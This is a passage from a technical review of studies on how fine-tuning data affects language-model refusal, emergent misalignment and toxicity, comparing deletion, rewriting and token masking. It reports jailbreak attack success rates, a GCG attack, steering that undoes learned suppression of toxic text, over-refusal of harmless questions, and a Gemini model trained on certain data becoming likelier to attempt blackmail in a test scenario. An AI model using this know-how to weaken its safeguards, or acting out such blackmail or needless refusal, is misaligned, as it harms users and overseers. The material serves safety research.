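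The choice of examples also makes a large difference when the training stays the same. On the same model and harmful requests as the low-conflict experiment, the safest groups chosen by SQSD gave ASRs between 1.4% and 12.8%, while the riskiest gave between 81.4% and 90.0%. These models were trained with LoRA, which explains part of the contrast with the ASRs of 52% or more for low-conflict examples, but not the gap between the safest and riskiest groups, which received identical training.

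The two explanations are compatible. Zhang and colleagues attribute the loss of refusal to a tendency to comply that builds up over all the examples, with some contributing more than others. The learning-rate experiment by Wang and colleagues fits this well. At every learning rate they tested, the ASR fell steadily from the riskiest group to the safest, but it was much lower overall at low rates. The damage seems to depend on the examples, up to a limit set by the training settings. This evidence comes from one model and one dataset. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) notes that researchers usually run these experiments once, with fixed settings, and have rarely explored the learning rate.

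For a developer who wants to clean a real dataset, the SafeTulu results are a better guide than the gaps between extreme groups. Those gaps involve models trained only on the riskiest fifth of a dataset, whereas a developer who deletes that fifth still trains on the other four fifths, which also weaken refusal. SafeTulu reduced the ASR of the three small models by 7 to 11 points and left it above 30%. Lowering the learning rate or using LoRA requires no scoring, so a gradient filter should also outperform those changes. SafeTulu's tests did not include that comparison.

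## Retraining experiments on refusal and misaligned advice

SafeTulu showed that deleting text can make a model harder to jailbreak. It didn't show which text causes a model to refuse, or whether removing that text would stop the refusals. Two studies from 2026 tested this by retraining, and their results seem to conflict. In one, refusal was the only one of seven behaviours that deletion could reduce. In the other, deleting the examples with the most influence on refusal hardly changed it, while rewriting them changed it a lot.

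### Deleting the likely sources of seven behaviours

Rosser and Lee started from OLMo-3 7B after mid-training, a stage between pretraining and SFT that concentrates on mathematics, code, instructions and worked reasoning. They fine-tuned it with LoRA on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of OLMo's own SFT data, and chose seven behaviours that became more common. The model more often used bold type, presented both sides of an issue, cited ethical frameworks such as utilitarianism, leaned politically liberal, favoured the Chinese government's positions, told users their feelings were valid, and refused harmful requests while suggesting an alternative.

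They ranked the training examples for each behaviour in four ways:

- EK-FAC gave ordinary influence scores.
- The activation method measured how fine-tuning had shifted the model's activations on prompts that bring out the behaviour, and looked for training examples with a similar shift.
- The probe was a simple classifier of activations. They trained it to separate invented responses that showed the behaviour strongly from invented responses that showed the opposite.
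- The LLM judge, Gemini 3 Flash, read each example and rated it from −5 to 5.

They then deleted the top 10%, or in a second round the top 25%, and retrained from the mid-trained model.

For most behaviours, no method did better than random deletion. The clearest case is telling users that their feelings are valid. Only about 0.2% of the examples contain "valid" alongside a word like "feelings" or "concern", yet deleting fifty times as many examples did not reduce how often the model did this. Deleting that 0.2% by keyword search would have been a useful test, since the rankings may have missed some of those examples. For instance, the judge was instructed to ignore an example's topic and look for indirect signals such as deference to the user.

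The probe's apparent reduction in the use of ethical frameworks came from a retrained model that had barely become an assistant and scored like the mid-trained model on the other behaviours too. For one pairing, the judge and both-sides answers, Rosser and Lee also deleted increasing numbers of examples. Both-sides answers declined as the data shrank, but random deletion produced the same decline.

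Refusal was the exception. Deleting the examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest reduced it clearly more than random deletion did.

To check the cause, Rosser and Lee fine-tuned the model on coding problems alone, and refusal did not increase. When they added the 25% of examples that the probe or the judge ranked highest, refusal rose above its level in the model retrained without the top 10%. This shows that the selected examples are enough to produce refusals. It is weaker evidence that the probe and the judge selected well, because a random quarter of the SFT data would also contain some refusals, and Rosser and Lee report no comparison with one.

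### Behaviours that the model already had

The coding-only model also showed the other six behaviours, although it used less bold type and validated feelings less often. Since it leaned liberal after training only on code, a few documents are unlikely to be responsible for that behaviour. Rosser and Lee suggest that the training signal may be spread thinly over all the data, or that the mid-trained model may already contain assistant-like characters with these habits, which almost any chat training brings out.

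They tested the second explanation by making the mid-trained model act more like an assistant without training it. In one test, they started its reasoning with "Okay,". Its scores moved towards the fine-tuned model's on most behaviours, but refusal did not rise. In another, they cut off a fine-tuned Olmo model's responses just before the behaviour appeared and let the mid-trained model continue. It showed most of the behaviours. The exceptions were refusal and validating feelings, so SFT seems to have added only these two.

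Whether a behaviour predates fine-tuning can't fully explain the effect of deletion. The model apparently learned both to refuse and to validate feelings during SFT, but deletion reduced only refusal.

Rosser and Lee also repeated the deletions for two behaviours, both-sides answers and validating feelings, starting from a model that had not been through mid-training and needed four times as much training to become a coherent assistant. Deletion worked somewhat better from this starting point, especially for validating feelings at 10%. Some of the gain may be spurious, because the models that showed less of a behaviour were often also worse assistants.

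The main model was a weak assistant. Only 49% of its responses counted as usable assistant answers, compared with 14.5% for the mid-trained model and 98% for the published Olmo model. With 100 questions per behaviour and many responses hard to use, a modest effect of deletion would be easy to miss.

Readers raised further objections when the results appeared online. One tried a quick replication of the bold-type experiment and reported that removing bold from the right data did help. According to this reader, the original experiment had changed only the coding examples. The replication also found bold type in 69% of the mid-trained model's answers, compared with 29% in the original, so less of the bold type would be due to SFT. The reader warned that the replication might contain subtle errors. Another objection was that the title, *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*,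 is too broad because the project did not filter pretraining data.

The same behaviour may arise at different training stages in different developers' models. Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports that most safety-relevant properties of Gemini models seem to come from pretraining and SFT together, with later stages such as reinforcement learning contributing little. The researchers do not extend this finding to other model families.

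### Deleting, upweighting and rewriting the same examples

A developer who finds an influential example can delete it, double its weight in the loss, or keep the prompt and replace the response. Luo and colleagues compared these three changes on the same examples.

Deleting an example, doubling its weight and rewriting its response might have different effects, because the influence formula gives a different predicted change for each. For an example with score s among N training examples, the predicted change is −s/N for deletion and s/N for doubling the weight. Rewriting removes the old response and adds a new one, so the predicted change is (s′ − s)/N, where s′ is the score of the same prompt with the new response.

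A model that has already learned the original response has a small gradient on it, so s is often small. The new response is unfamiliar and can have a much larger gradient. With s = 0.2 and s′ = 3, deletion changes the behaviour by −0.2/N and rewriting changes it by 2.8/N, fourteen times as much. Luo and colleagues rewrote their selected examples, recalculated the scores with the model held fixed, and found a large shift in the intended direction. Rewriting changes an example too much for the formula to predict the effect accurately, so they use the scores only to decide which examples to rewrite.

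For the refusal experiment, they trained OLMo2-7B on 64,000 examples from the Tulu 3 mixture. They scored every example with EK-FAC, using refusals of 300 harmful requests as the target behaviour, and took the 1,600 highest-scoring and 1,600 lowest-scoring examples, each 2.5% of the data. They call these sets "helpful" and "harmful" for their predicted effect on refusal, not for their content.

The new responses came from two fixed lists, one of 100 refusals that mention safety rules and one of 20 statements of compliance, such as "Absolutely, I am fully ready to comply with your request." The table shows scores on three sets of prompts. The harmful WildJailbreak prompts contain jailbreaks, HarmBench contains harmful requests, and XSTest uses harmless questions that sound dangerous to check for unnecessary refusals. Higher is better in every column.

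| Change | Examples changed | WildJailbreak, harmful | HarmBench | XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.792 | 0.841 | 0.516 |
| Rewritten as refusals | "Helpful" | 0.880 | 0.859 | 0.252 |
| | "Harmful" | 0.831 | 0.838 | 0.368 |
| | Random | 0.795 | 0.844 | 0.504 |
| Rewritten as compliance | "Helpful" | 0.334 | 0.416 | 0.252 |
| | "Harmful" | 0.471 | 0.584 | 0.420 |
| | Random | 0.346 | 0.631 | 0.444 |
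| Doubled in weight | "Helpful" | 0.779 | 0.816 | 0.536 |
| | "Harmful" | 0.784 | 0.863 | 0.544 |
| | Random | 0.793 | 0.853 | 0.524 |
| Deleted | "Helpful" | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.472 |
| | "Harmful" | 0.784 | 0.825 | 0.516 |
| | Random | 0.763 | 0.806 | 0.600 |

Deleting and upweighting examples had almost none of the effects that the influence scores predicted. Doubling the weight of the "helpful" examples and deleting the "harmful" ones should each have strengthened refusal, but both slightly lowered the WildJailbreak score. All four changes based on influence moved this score by 0.013 or less, while deleting random examples moved it by 0.029. On HarmBench, doubling the weight of the "harmful" examples gave the highest score in the table.

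Rewriting the responses had much larger effects, but not all of them support the influence scores. When the new responses were refusals, the choice of examples mattered, since the WildJailbreak score rose by 0.088 with the "helpful" set and by 0.003 with the random set. When the new responses were statements of compliance, the score fell to 0.334 with the "helpful" set and 0.346 with the random set, so the fall comes mostly from training on 1,600 statements of compliance, whichever prompts they follow. Influence-based selection did have a larger effect on HarmBench, where the score was 0.416 with the "helpful" set and 0.631 with the random set.

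The training that increased refusal also lowered the XSTest score from 0.516 to 0.252, which Luo and colleagues attribute to over-refusal of harmless questions. That is plausible, but the score fell to exactly the same level when they rewrote the same examples as compliance, which over-refusal can't easily explain. A test on harmless WildJailbreak prompts doesn't clarify the cause, because its score rose after training on refusals and fell after training on compliance, the opposite of what a measure of helpfulness should show.

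These refusal results come from one model at an early stage of training, and the table has no error bars. Luo and colleagues tested the paper's main behaviour, declining to answer unanswerable questions, on four models. OLMo2-7B declined 46.9% of unanswerable questions without any change, 50.2% after they rewrote random examples as refusals to answer, 59.7% after they rewrote "helpful" examples, and 63.3% after they rewrote "harmful" ones. The model also declined more questions that it could have answered.

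Rewriting responses worked for examples at both ends of the ranking. When the new responses were refusals, selecting examples by the absolute value of their influence score worked about as well as taking the sign into account. The score seems to find prompts relevant to the behaviour, regardless of what the original response trains the model to do. This helps in choosing what to rewrite, but it doesn't show that the original text caused the behaviour.

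Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* found a similar contrast between deletion and replacement without using gradients. Its experiments trained the base version of Gemini 3 Flash on 10,000 prompts from Olmo's SFT data, with responses either from a newer Gemini model or from Olmo's original data. Training on the Gemini responses, but not the Olmo ones, made the model doubt that the year was 2026 and made it more likely to attempt blackmail in an artificial test scenario.

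An automatic rater identified 734 prompts where a response mentioned a date and 540 where a response involved role-play. Replacing the Gemini responses to the date prompts with Olmo's largely removed the confusion about the year, and doing the same for the role-play prompts largely removed the blackmail. Dropping the same prompts from the data had almost no effect on either. Google DeepMind's researchers think that when the clearest examples are dropped, the model still learns the behaviour from related examples that remain. They think replacing the responses prevents this by giving the model something else to learn on those prompts. They don't know which features of the remaining examples produce the behaviour.

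### Looking for refusals that misfire

Training on refusals can make a model refuse too much, so a developer may want to find and delete the ones that do more harm than good. Habibi, Lee and Seif El-Nasr (2026), in *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, looked for them by building a small, readable model of when Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct refuses. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks activations down into thousands of features, many of which respond to a recognisable kind of text. The method has four steps:

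1. Select features that respond differently to harmful and harmless prompts. This left 75 of the 12,288 features in one layer.
2. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-probability of "I can't" from these features. If X holds the features for several thousand prompts and Y the log-probabilities, the weights are W = U⁻¹XᵀY, where U = XᵀX + λI and λ is a penalty on large weights.
3. Take one training step on a single prompt and response, and measure the changes in the features (ΔX) and in the log-probabilities (ΔY).
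4. Calculate the resulting change in the weights, ΔW ≈ U⁻¹(ΔXᵀY + XᵀΔY − ΔU·W), where ΔU is the change in U.

The calculation separates a change in how the model represents prompts from a change in how readily it refuses them. It also links each training example to particular features. In one example, the assistant refuses to write a story about murdering a warthog. Training on it strengthened the link between refusal and a feature for violent scenes, as one would hope. It also strengthened the link for a feature about religious and ethnic groups, and weakened the link for one about copyright permission.

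The linear model predicts the real model's refusals poorly. On a mixture of harmful and harmless prompts, its predictions were 69.6% accurate, compared with 68.0% for always guessing the more common outcome. It beat this baseline by more on a balanced set of harmful prompts, with 63.9% accuracy against 50%. The overall influence score for a training example, ΔW · W, is also hard to interpret, because it is positive if the example reinforces the linear model's existing weights, and most of the largest weights predict compliance.

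The ranking also depends heavily on whether the scores are divided by the gradient norm. The divided and undivided scores had a correlation of −0.80. Habibi and colleagues kept the undivided scores partly because the divided ones reversed the order they expected between refusals and ordinary answers. This makes the expected order weaker evidence for the method.

The test used 200 training examples, half of them refusals of harmful requests and half ordinary answers. One model was retrained without the examples that an automatic rule had flagged, and another without those that human reviewers had judged to be misdirected after looking at the features each example affected. An LLM judge then assessed the models on 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. The counts below are calculated from the reported precision and recall.

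| Training data | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 74 | 4 | 85.0% |
| All 200 examples | 97 | 38 | 79.5% |
| Without automatically flagged examples | 96 | 36 | 80.0% |
| Without examples rejected by reviewers | 96 | 28 | 84.0% |

The automatic rule improved the result by one prompt out of 200. The reviewers' choices improved it by nine, because the model refused ten fewer harmless prompts and only one fewer harmful prompt. But these models also trained on fewer examples, with a different balance of refusals and answers, which alone could have reduced over-refusal. Habibi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not compare against random deletion, used only one seed, and drew their selection and test prompts from overlapping pools. The method looks more useful for suggesting examples for a person to read than for choosing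 which ones to delete.

### Some bad advice does more damage than the rest

Deleting harmful examples from a dataset reduces emergent misalignment, but that doesn't show whether all harmful examples contribute equally. In *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice*, Paulo, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) tested this on data where every example was bad. They fine-tuned an Olmo chat model on 5,900 pieces of wrong career advice, asked it 44 general questions ten times each, and had another language model rate the answers. About 45% of the answers were misaligned, compared with less than 5% before fine-tuning.

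They built the behaviour gradient from the fine-tuned model's own answers, weighting each answer's gradient by the answer's rating minus the average rating for that question. This contrasts good and bad answers to the same question and avoids measuring a behaviour by the probability of one fixed response. They scored the training examples with EK-FAC, removed 20% in various ways and retrained. Each result averages 12 runs, with four random starting points and three data orders.

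| 20% removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| None | about 45% |
| Random | almost unchanged |
| Most influential | about 40% |
| Least influential | almost 55% |
| Most harmful according to WildGuard | no significant change |
| Least harmful according to WildGuard | about 47% |

This is good evidence that the examples have unequal effects and that the influence scores capture some of the difference. WildGuard, a safety classifier, was less informative, although it correctly labelled all the advice as harmful. Rankings by training loss or length also predicted little. But the practical benefit of deletion was small, since a model trained without the worst fifth of the examples would still give misaligned answers 40% of the time.

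The scores also rank the examples between the two extremes. When Paulo and colleagues divided the data into ten groups by score and trained a separate model on each, misalignment tended to fall from the most influential group to the least influential. Training on the most influential tenth produced a misalignment rate about 20 percentage points higher than training on a random tenth, and training on the least influential tenth produced a rate about 20 points lower. Rankings based on half the test questions worked as well as rankings based on all of them, so the scores don't simply reflect the questions used to compute them.

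The reason some advice does more damage is less clear. In one of the most influential examples, the advice to a paralegal who wants to move into software is to learn COBOL or get a certificate in typewriting. In one of the least influential, the advice to a business analyst who wants to work in sales is to read about negotiation and practise pitches with friends, which is reasonable. But when a language model rated the advice for wrongness, overconfidence and other qualities, the ratings correlated only moderately with influence and were less effective than influence scores for choosing training data.

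Part of the difference may come from how well the model learned to give bad career advice. It did so about 95% of the time after training on all the data, but just under 80% of the time after training on the least influential fifth. Examples that teach bad career advice less well would probably also cause less misalignment elsewhere.

The ranking of examples depends on which model produces the scores. Paulo and colleagues compared scores from Olmo, Qwen and Llama models. On bad advice about cars, most pairs of models had a rank correlation between 0.3 and 0.6, but some correlations for career and educational advice were negative. For comparison, two runs of the same model with different seeds had correlations of 0.75 to 0.85. Scores from another model still helped choose examples for removal, but usually less than the model's own scores.

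Luo and colleagues found somewhat better transfer when they rewrote examples. The Olmo models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters shared 41.5% of their highest-ranked examples, and the smaller model's ranking generally beat random selection on all three other models tested. A developer could therefore try a small proxy model first, but would probably lose some accuracy.

### Influence scores against probes and judges

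Before using their methods on ordinary SFT data, Rosser and Lee tested them on the mixture of 6,000 risky financial answers and 6,000 harmless conversations. Every method deleted 6,000 examples, so a perfect one would have removed all the risky financial answers.

| Deletion method | Financial examples deleted | Financial examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 6,000 | 18.72% |
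| Random | 3,019 | 2,981 | 13.94% |
| EK-FAC | 4,249 | 1,751 | 12.15% |
| Activations | 4,058 | 1,942 | 6.14% |
| Probe | 4,583 | 1,417 | 2.65% |
| LLM judge | 5,837 | 163 | 0.00% |

EK-FAC needed far more computation than the probe and beat random deletion by only 1.8 points. Each rate comes from 800 answers, so that gap could easily be due to chance. EK-FAC also deleted more of the financial advice than the activation method did, but left twice as much misalignment. It may have missed the most damaging examples, or the retrained models may have differed by chance.

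Paulo and colleagues got the opposite result when they repeated their experiment on a mixture of half bad and half good career advice. WildGuard identified the bad examples almost perfectly, with an AUC of 0.9998, while EK-FAC was clearly worse at 0.9171. But deleting the 20% of examples that EK-FAC ranked highest led to slightly less misalignment than deleting WildGuard's top 20%.

The difference between the two results could be explained by how much data was deleted. In a mixture that is half bad, a developer who deletes 20% of the examples can remove at most two fifths of the bad ones. All the examples WildGuard removed were bad, which left 37.5% of the remaining data bad. About 96% of the examples EK-FAC removed were bad, which left 38.5%. Because the remaining datasets were almost equally contaminated, the result depended on which bad examples were removed, and influence scores help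 choose them. When a developer deletes half the data, a good judge can remove nearly all the bad examples, so how strongly each one affects the model no longer matters. This explanation fits the numbers, but nobody has compared the same methods at both deletion levels on the same mixture.

The two studies also built their influence scores differently. Paulo and colleagues contrasted good and bad answers, and contrast made a large difference in He and colleagues' search for harmless-looking examples that weaken refusal. The EK-FAC curvature correction is a less likely explanation, because Paulo and colleagues found it only slightly better than plain gradient cosines.

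Luo and colleagues found that, on OLMo2-1B, EK-FAC influence scores were better for choosing which examples to rewrite than gradient dot products and cosines, gradient norm, loss, a probe or random selection. When they rewrote the chosen examples as refusals to answer, most of the alternatives did little better than random selection, so a large gradient norm or a high loss was a poor guide to which examples were worth changing.

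The probe did badly in this test because it found the examples that most clearly involved unanswerable questions, and many of these already had a response that declined to answer. Replacing one refusal with another changes very little. The same examples might be the right ones to delete, however. When Luo and colleagues rewrote the probe's examples to encourage answering, the effect was initially larger than with examples chosen by influence scores, but it faded later in training.

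A fairer comparison would be against an LLM judge that looks for unanswerable questions with confident answers. Luo and colleagues did not test one, so they show that influence scores beat other numerical scores but not that a developer needs gradients to find the right examples.

In Rosser and Lee's experiments, the probe was much cheaper than EK-FAC or the LLM judge, and the probe and the judge gave the best results for refusal. EK-FAC took about two hours on eight H200 GPUs, mostly to compute curvature estimates that all the behaviours could share. The judge had to reread the whole dataset for each behaviour, and for five behaviours it cost more than EK-FAC. But retraining cost more than any of the scoring methods, so an inaccurate ranking could waste more money than the probe saves.

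### Why deletion reduces refusal in one study and not in another

Rosser and Lee reduced refusal by deleting training text, but Luo and colleagues did not. The two studies differ in almost every way that might explain the different results, and experiments so far have only partly tested these explanations.

| Possible explanation | Closest test | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Amount deleted | Luo and colleagues deleted 1.25% to 5% and found no steady trend for unanswerable questions | Larger deletions on the same data |
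| Selection method | Rosser and Lee compared four methods on the same data, and the probe and judge did best for refusal | A probe or judge on Luo and colleagues' data |
| Data mixture | Paulo and colleagues found WildGuard much more useful in mixed advice than in purely bad advice | The effect of the mixture on refusal |
| Behaviour present before SFT | Rosser and Lee restarted from an earlier model, and deletion worked somewhat better | Refusal, which was not one of the two behaviours they repeated |
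| Other examples filling the gap | Google DeepMind found that replacing responses worked where dropping prompts did not | Refusal and jailbreak resistance |

The small amount deleted may well be the explanation. The Tulu 3 mixture contains a good deal of safety data. If that data made up a tenth of the examples, deleting the most influential 2.5% of the mixture would leave at least three quarters of the safety data, which may be enough to learn from. Rosser and Lee deleted four to ten times as large a share. Rewriting avoids this limit because even a small number of new responses can have a large effect by contradicting the remaining examples.

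The selection method probably matters too. Luo and colleagues used only EK-FAC for refusal, and it was not among the best methods for refusal in the other study. SafeTulu shows that a gradient score can identify data worth deleting, but Reddy and colleagues deleted a fifth of the data and were looking for text that weakens refusal, which may be a different problem from finding the text that creates it.

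One experiment could distinguish between these two explanations. It would delete 2.5%, 10% and 25% of Luo and colleagues' 64,000 examples, chosen by EK-FAC, by a probe and at random, and repeat each run with several seeds. If deleting EK-FAC's choices reduced refusal as much as deleting the probe's choices at the larger amounts, the size of the deletion would be the main cause of the disagreement. If deleting EK-FAC's choices had about the same effect as random deletion while deleting the probe's choices reduced refusal, the influence scores would be the cause.

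## Training with single tokens masked or penalised

Deleting a training example removes all its tokens, so the experiments on whole examples can't show which tokens mattered. A more direct test is to keep the text but change how the model trains on selected tokens. Masking a token removes its loss but keeps it as context. Penalising a token reverses the sign of its loss, so the model learns not to predict it.

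### Penalising tokens that promote toxicity

Coalson and colleagues first tried to reduce toxicity by removing whole examples, each a chunk of 2,048 tokens. They trained Pythia-160M on a billion tokens of web text, scored every example for its influence on toxic completions, removed the examples with the highest scores and retrained from scratch. Removing up to 10% of the data lowered toxicity by at most 10%. Removing half lowered it by 33% but raised perplexity by 21%. Perplexity is the exponential of the average token loss, so a higher value means the model predicts text less well.

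This experiment used plain influence scores, which favour text full of common words. Coalson and colleagues don't report using a contrastive score to remove whole examples, so the failure may come from the score rather than from working with whole examples.

Their method, IF-Guide, has five steps:

1. Score every training token by its influence on toxic completions minus its influence on safe ones.
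2. Mark the tokens whose scores are above the 99th percentile, which is about 10 million of the billion.
3. Rank the documents by the number of marked tokens they contain and by the sum of those tokens' scores. The ranking uses the harmonic mean of the two measures, so a document must do well on both.
4. Go through the documents in this order and select each marked token and its immediate neighbours, stopping at 20 million tokens, or 2% of the data.
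5. Train a new model with a penalty on the selected tokens.

The new training loss is

**−(sum of log p over the other tokens) + λ · (sum of log p over the selected tokens)**

where p is the probability the model gives to the training token. Setting λ to 0 masks the selected tokens, and a positive λ penalises them. The main experiments use λ = 1.

The table shows results for Pythia-1B. The researchers measured toxicity by sampling 25 short completions per prompt, taking the highest toxicity classifier score among them, and averaging these scores over up to 10,000 prompts.

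| Method | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.585 | 18.74 |
| Replacing documents that contain listed words | 0.458 | 18.48 |
| Replacing documents that a classifier rates toxic | 0.375 | 18.58 |
| Preference training (DPO) | 0.437 | 19.14 |
| IF-Guide | 0.118 | 22.22 |

IF-Guide reduced toxicity far more than the other methods, but it made the model noticeably worse at predicting ordinary text, raising perplexity above the 20.80 of an untreated 410-million-parameter model. The increase was much smaller when the researchers started from a pretrained model and trained it further with the penalty on up to 800 million tokens. Perplexity then rose by at most 0.5%, and toxicity fell by a factor of 3.0 to 4.9.

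Coalson and colleagues tested proxy models by choosing tokens with each of four models and training the other three on the result. Toxicity changed by at most 0.044 and perplexity by at most 2.67 compared with training a model on its own selection.

### Separating the choice of tokens from the penalty

The main comparison can't show whether influence scores are a good way to choose tokens, because IF-Guide penalises the tokens it selects while the two filters only replace theirs. An appendix helps separate the effect of token selection from that of the penalty by varying λ for Pythia-410M while keeping the selected tokens the same.

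| Training of Pythia-410M | Expected maximum toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.571 | 20.80 |
| Replacing documents that a classifier rates toxic | 0.356 | 20.60 |
| Masking the selected tokens (λ = 0) | 0.30 | 20.78 |
| Penalising the selected tokens (λ = 1) | 0.14 | 21.88 |

Masking alone gives about three fifths of the total reduction and doesn't raise perplexity. The penalty gives the rest but does raise perplexity. In the influence formula, masking reduces a token's weight from 1 to 0, while a penalty with λ = 1 reduces it to −1, so the formula predicts that the penalty will have twice the effect of masking. The actual reductions were 0.27 for masking and 0.43 for the penalty, a ratio of 1.6. The penalty therefore behaves roughly like a stronger form of masking. Above λ = 1, training became unstable and the models repeated tokens endlessly. One likely reason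 is that log p has no lower limit, so the model can keep lowering its loss by making the selected tokens less and less probable.

In a more equal comparison, influence-based selection beats the toxicity classifier only modestly, 0.30 against 0.356. Even here, the methods differ in more than how they select text, because the filter replaces whole documents and IF-Guide masks single tokens. The ablations don't test masking a random 2% of tokens, or applying an equal penalty to tokens chosen by a word list or a classifier. Masking random tokens would probably have little effect on toxicity, but a word list might find many of the tokens that matter.

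The procedure selects tokens partly by their scores and partly by whether they are next to a high-scoring token. Selecting only the highest-scoring tokens was ineffective in preliminary experiments. About 10 million tokens score above the threshold, so at least half of the 20 million penalised tokens were selected only because they were next to one of these.

Without these neighbours, IF-Guide can penalise at most 10 million tokens, and toxicity was 0.44. Including them lowered toxicity to 0.32 with only 5 million tokens penalised, so the benefit doesn't come only from penalising more tokens. But including two neighbours on each side raised toxicity to 0.48, which Coalson and colleagues attribute to penalising too much harmless context. These results fit the expectation that scores for single tokens are noisy and become more reliable when combined over a passage.

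### Low toxicity and refusal

The IF-Guide experiments measure how often a model continues a text with abusive language. The models were not trained to refuse requests, and they can get a low toxicity score by changing the subject. A model could also give polite, accurate instructions for making a weapon and score close to zero.

Coalson and colleagues tested an attack on Pythia-410M, using GCG on 100 prompts to search for an added string that would make the model produce a particular highly toxic completion. The IF-Guide model's output was toxic in 22% of cases, compared with 39% to 43% for the untreated model and one trained with DPO. They call this figure an attack success rate, but it isn't comparable with the share of harmful requests that a chat model answers. The result is evidence of resistance to attacks that elicit toxic text, but resistance to jailbreaks remains untested.

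The penalised model also seems to have kept the ability to write toxic text. The researchers calculated the difference between its average final-layer activations on toxic and non-toxic prompts. Subtracting a multiple of this difference from the activations as the model ran raised its expected maximum toxicity to 1.0, the maximum possible. Steering the untreated Pythia-1B with its own activation difference only moved its toxicity between 0.47 and 0.69. So the penalty appears to have taught the model to suppress toxic language, and someone with access to the model's internals could undo that suppression.

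### Masking risky tokens during fine-tuning

*Token-level Data Selection for Safe LLM Fine-tuning* tests token selection on chat models and measures whether they still refuse. Its method, TOSS, needs two reference models made from the original chat model. One is a safety-degraded model fine-tuned on harmful answers, and the other is a utility model fine-tuned on useful ones. A token's score is its loss under the utility model minus its loss under the safety-degraded model:

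**score = log p(safety-degraded model) − log p(utility model)**

If the safety-degraded model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the utility model gives it 0.1, the score is log 6, or about 1.8. A token that both models give the same probability scores zero. TOSS ranks all the response tokens in the dataset together and masks the top 10%.

TOSS computes no gradients for the training text, but its score is closely related to gradient alignment. If the safety-degraded model's parameters differ from the utility model's by a small amount Δ, the difference in a token's log-probability is approximately −g · Δ, where g is the gradient of the token's loss. This is the alignment score with Δ in place of the behaviour gradient. Training on a high-scoring token would therefore push the model towards the safety-degraded one.

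The researchers fine-tuned two chat models with LoRA on 90,000 ordinary instructions mixed with 22,000 harmful requests and answers. The table shows attack success rates on HEx-PHI, where any response without a stock refusal phrase counts as a success. SEAL is an earlier method that learns to rank whole examples, and TOSS-Pro is a refined version of TOSS.

| Training | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama-2-7B-Chat |
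|---|---|---|
| All tokens | 87.0% | 87.6% |
| Random 10% of tokens masked | 82.7% | 87.3% |
| 10% of examples removed by SEAL | 73.9% | 82.4% |
| 10% of tokens masked by TOSS | 54.5% | 58.8% |
| 10% of tokens masked by TOSS-Pro | 43.6% | 59.1% |

TOSS did about 28 percentage points better than random masking on both models, with the same intervention and number of masked tokens. This is the clearest evidence so far that the choice of training tokens can matter for refusal. The models also became more useful. On ordinary instructions, GPT-4o preferred the Llama-3 model's answers to those of the model trained on all tokens 68% of the time, compared with 48% for random masking. But both models still answered more than half of the harmful requests after TOSS, so much of the damage remained.

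The comparison is not entirely fair to SEAL, which removes whole examples. About a fifth of the examples are harmful, so removing a tenth of all examples leaves at least half of the harmful ones. TOSS masks a tenth of the tokens instead, which could cover a larger share of the harmful text if harmful answers are shorter than ordinary ones. The paper reports that TOSS also did better than SEAL at other removal rates.

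TOSS may mainly be finding the harmful examples. It masked a much larger share of the tokens in harmful examples than in ordinary ones, and many ordinary examples lost almost no tokens. When the researchers masked the same share of tokens in every example, safety was clearly worse. The safety-degraded model also learned from the same kind of red-teaming conversations as the mixture contained, and a developer looking for unknown problems wouldn't have that advantage. In one test, the researchers left privacy violations out of the safety-degraded model's training data and then added such examples to the mixture. TOSS still lowered the ASR from 87.6% to 53.0%, so the scores carry over to a category of harm that the safety-degraded model hasn't seen.

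A useful baseline would mask every response token in the examples that a safety classifier flags. If that worked as well as TOSS, there would be little need to score single tokens. The closest test averaged TOSS's scores over each example and removed the highest-scoring examples. It did much worse than TOSS, but it could remove only half of the harmful examples.

#### Position and reference models

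Position alone was a poor way to choose which tokens to mask. Masking the first five tokens of every response made the model safer but less useful. In many tasks the response starts with the answer, such as the letter of the correct multiple-choice option, so masking the first tokens removes what the model most needs to learn. TOSS often kept such tokens and masked later ones, including phrases about breaking into a safe and some words with no obvious connection to harm.

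Both reference models are necessary. Using only the safety-degraded model improved safety but sharply reduced usefulness, while using only the utility model improved usefulness but not safety. The quality of the safety-degraded model also matters. The researchers trained three versions of it for Llama-2, on 1,300, 1,000 and 500 harmful examples, and used each to choose which tokens to mask. GPT-4o preferred the resulting models' answers to harmful requests over those of the model trained on all tokens 69%, 56% and 44% of the time, respectively, so masking with the weakest version was worse than not masking.

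To correct for a weak reference model, TOSS-Pro adds the examples containing the highest-scoring tokens to the safety-degraded model's training data and repeats the scoring. After two rounds, all three versions led to a preference rate of about 74%. In a test on Llama-3, adding random examples instead gave no improvement.

The selected tokens were less useful for other models. Training Llama-3.2-1B on the tokens chosen for Llama-3-8B gave a preference rate of 70% on harmful requests, compared with 66% for the best alternative. For Llama-3-8B itself, the figures were 88% and 69%.

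#### Data without harmful answers

The researchers also tried TOSS on a dataset with no openly harmful answers. They combined the 90,000 ordinary instructions with examples that earlier studies had found to weaken refusal, including those He and colleagues selected. This test comes closest to the problem of finding harmless-looking text that damages safety.

The improvement was small. On HEx-PHI, GPT-4o preferred the TOSS model to the model trained on all tokens 55.8% of the time, compared with 55.6% for SEAL. On another set of harmful requests, the rates were 57.6% and 51.8%. This experiment had no random-masking control. In the main experiment, random masking reached 65% on HEx-PHI with the same starting model, so a rate of 56% could easily arise even if the tokens were chosen at random. So far, TOSS has shown a large advantage only on data in which a fifth of the examples are openly harmful.

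### Constraining the words of a refusal

Two other methods use "safety tokens", meaning entries in the model's vocabulary rather than positions in the training text. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* finds them by comparing a chat model with its base model. The chat model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, writes safe responses to harmful requests, and both models then predict each next token of those responses. An entry's score is how much higher a probability the chat model gives it than the base model does, on average. The ten highest-scoring entries include "I", "cannot", "can", "provide" and a comma.

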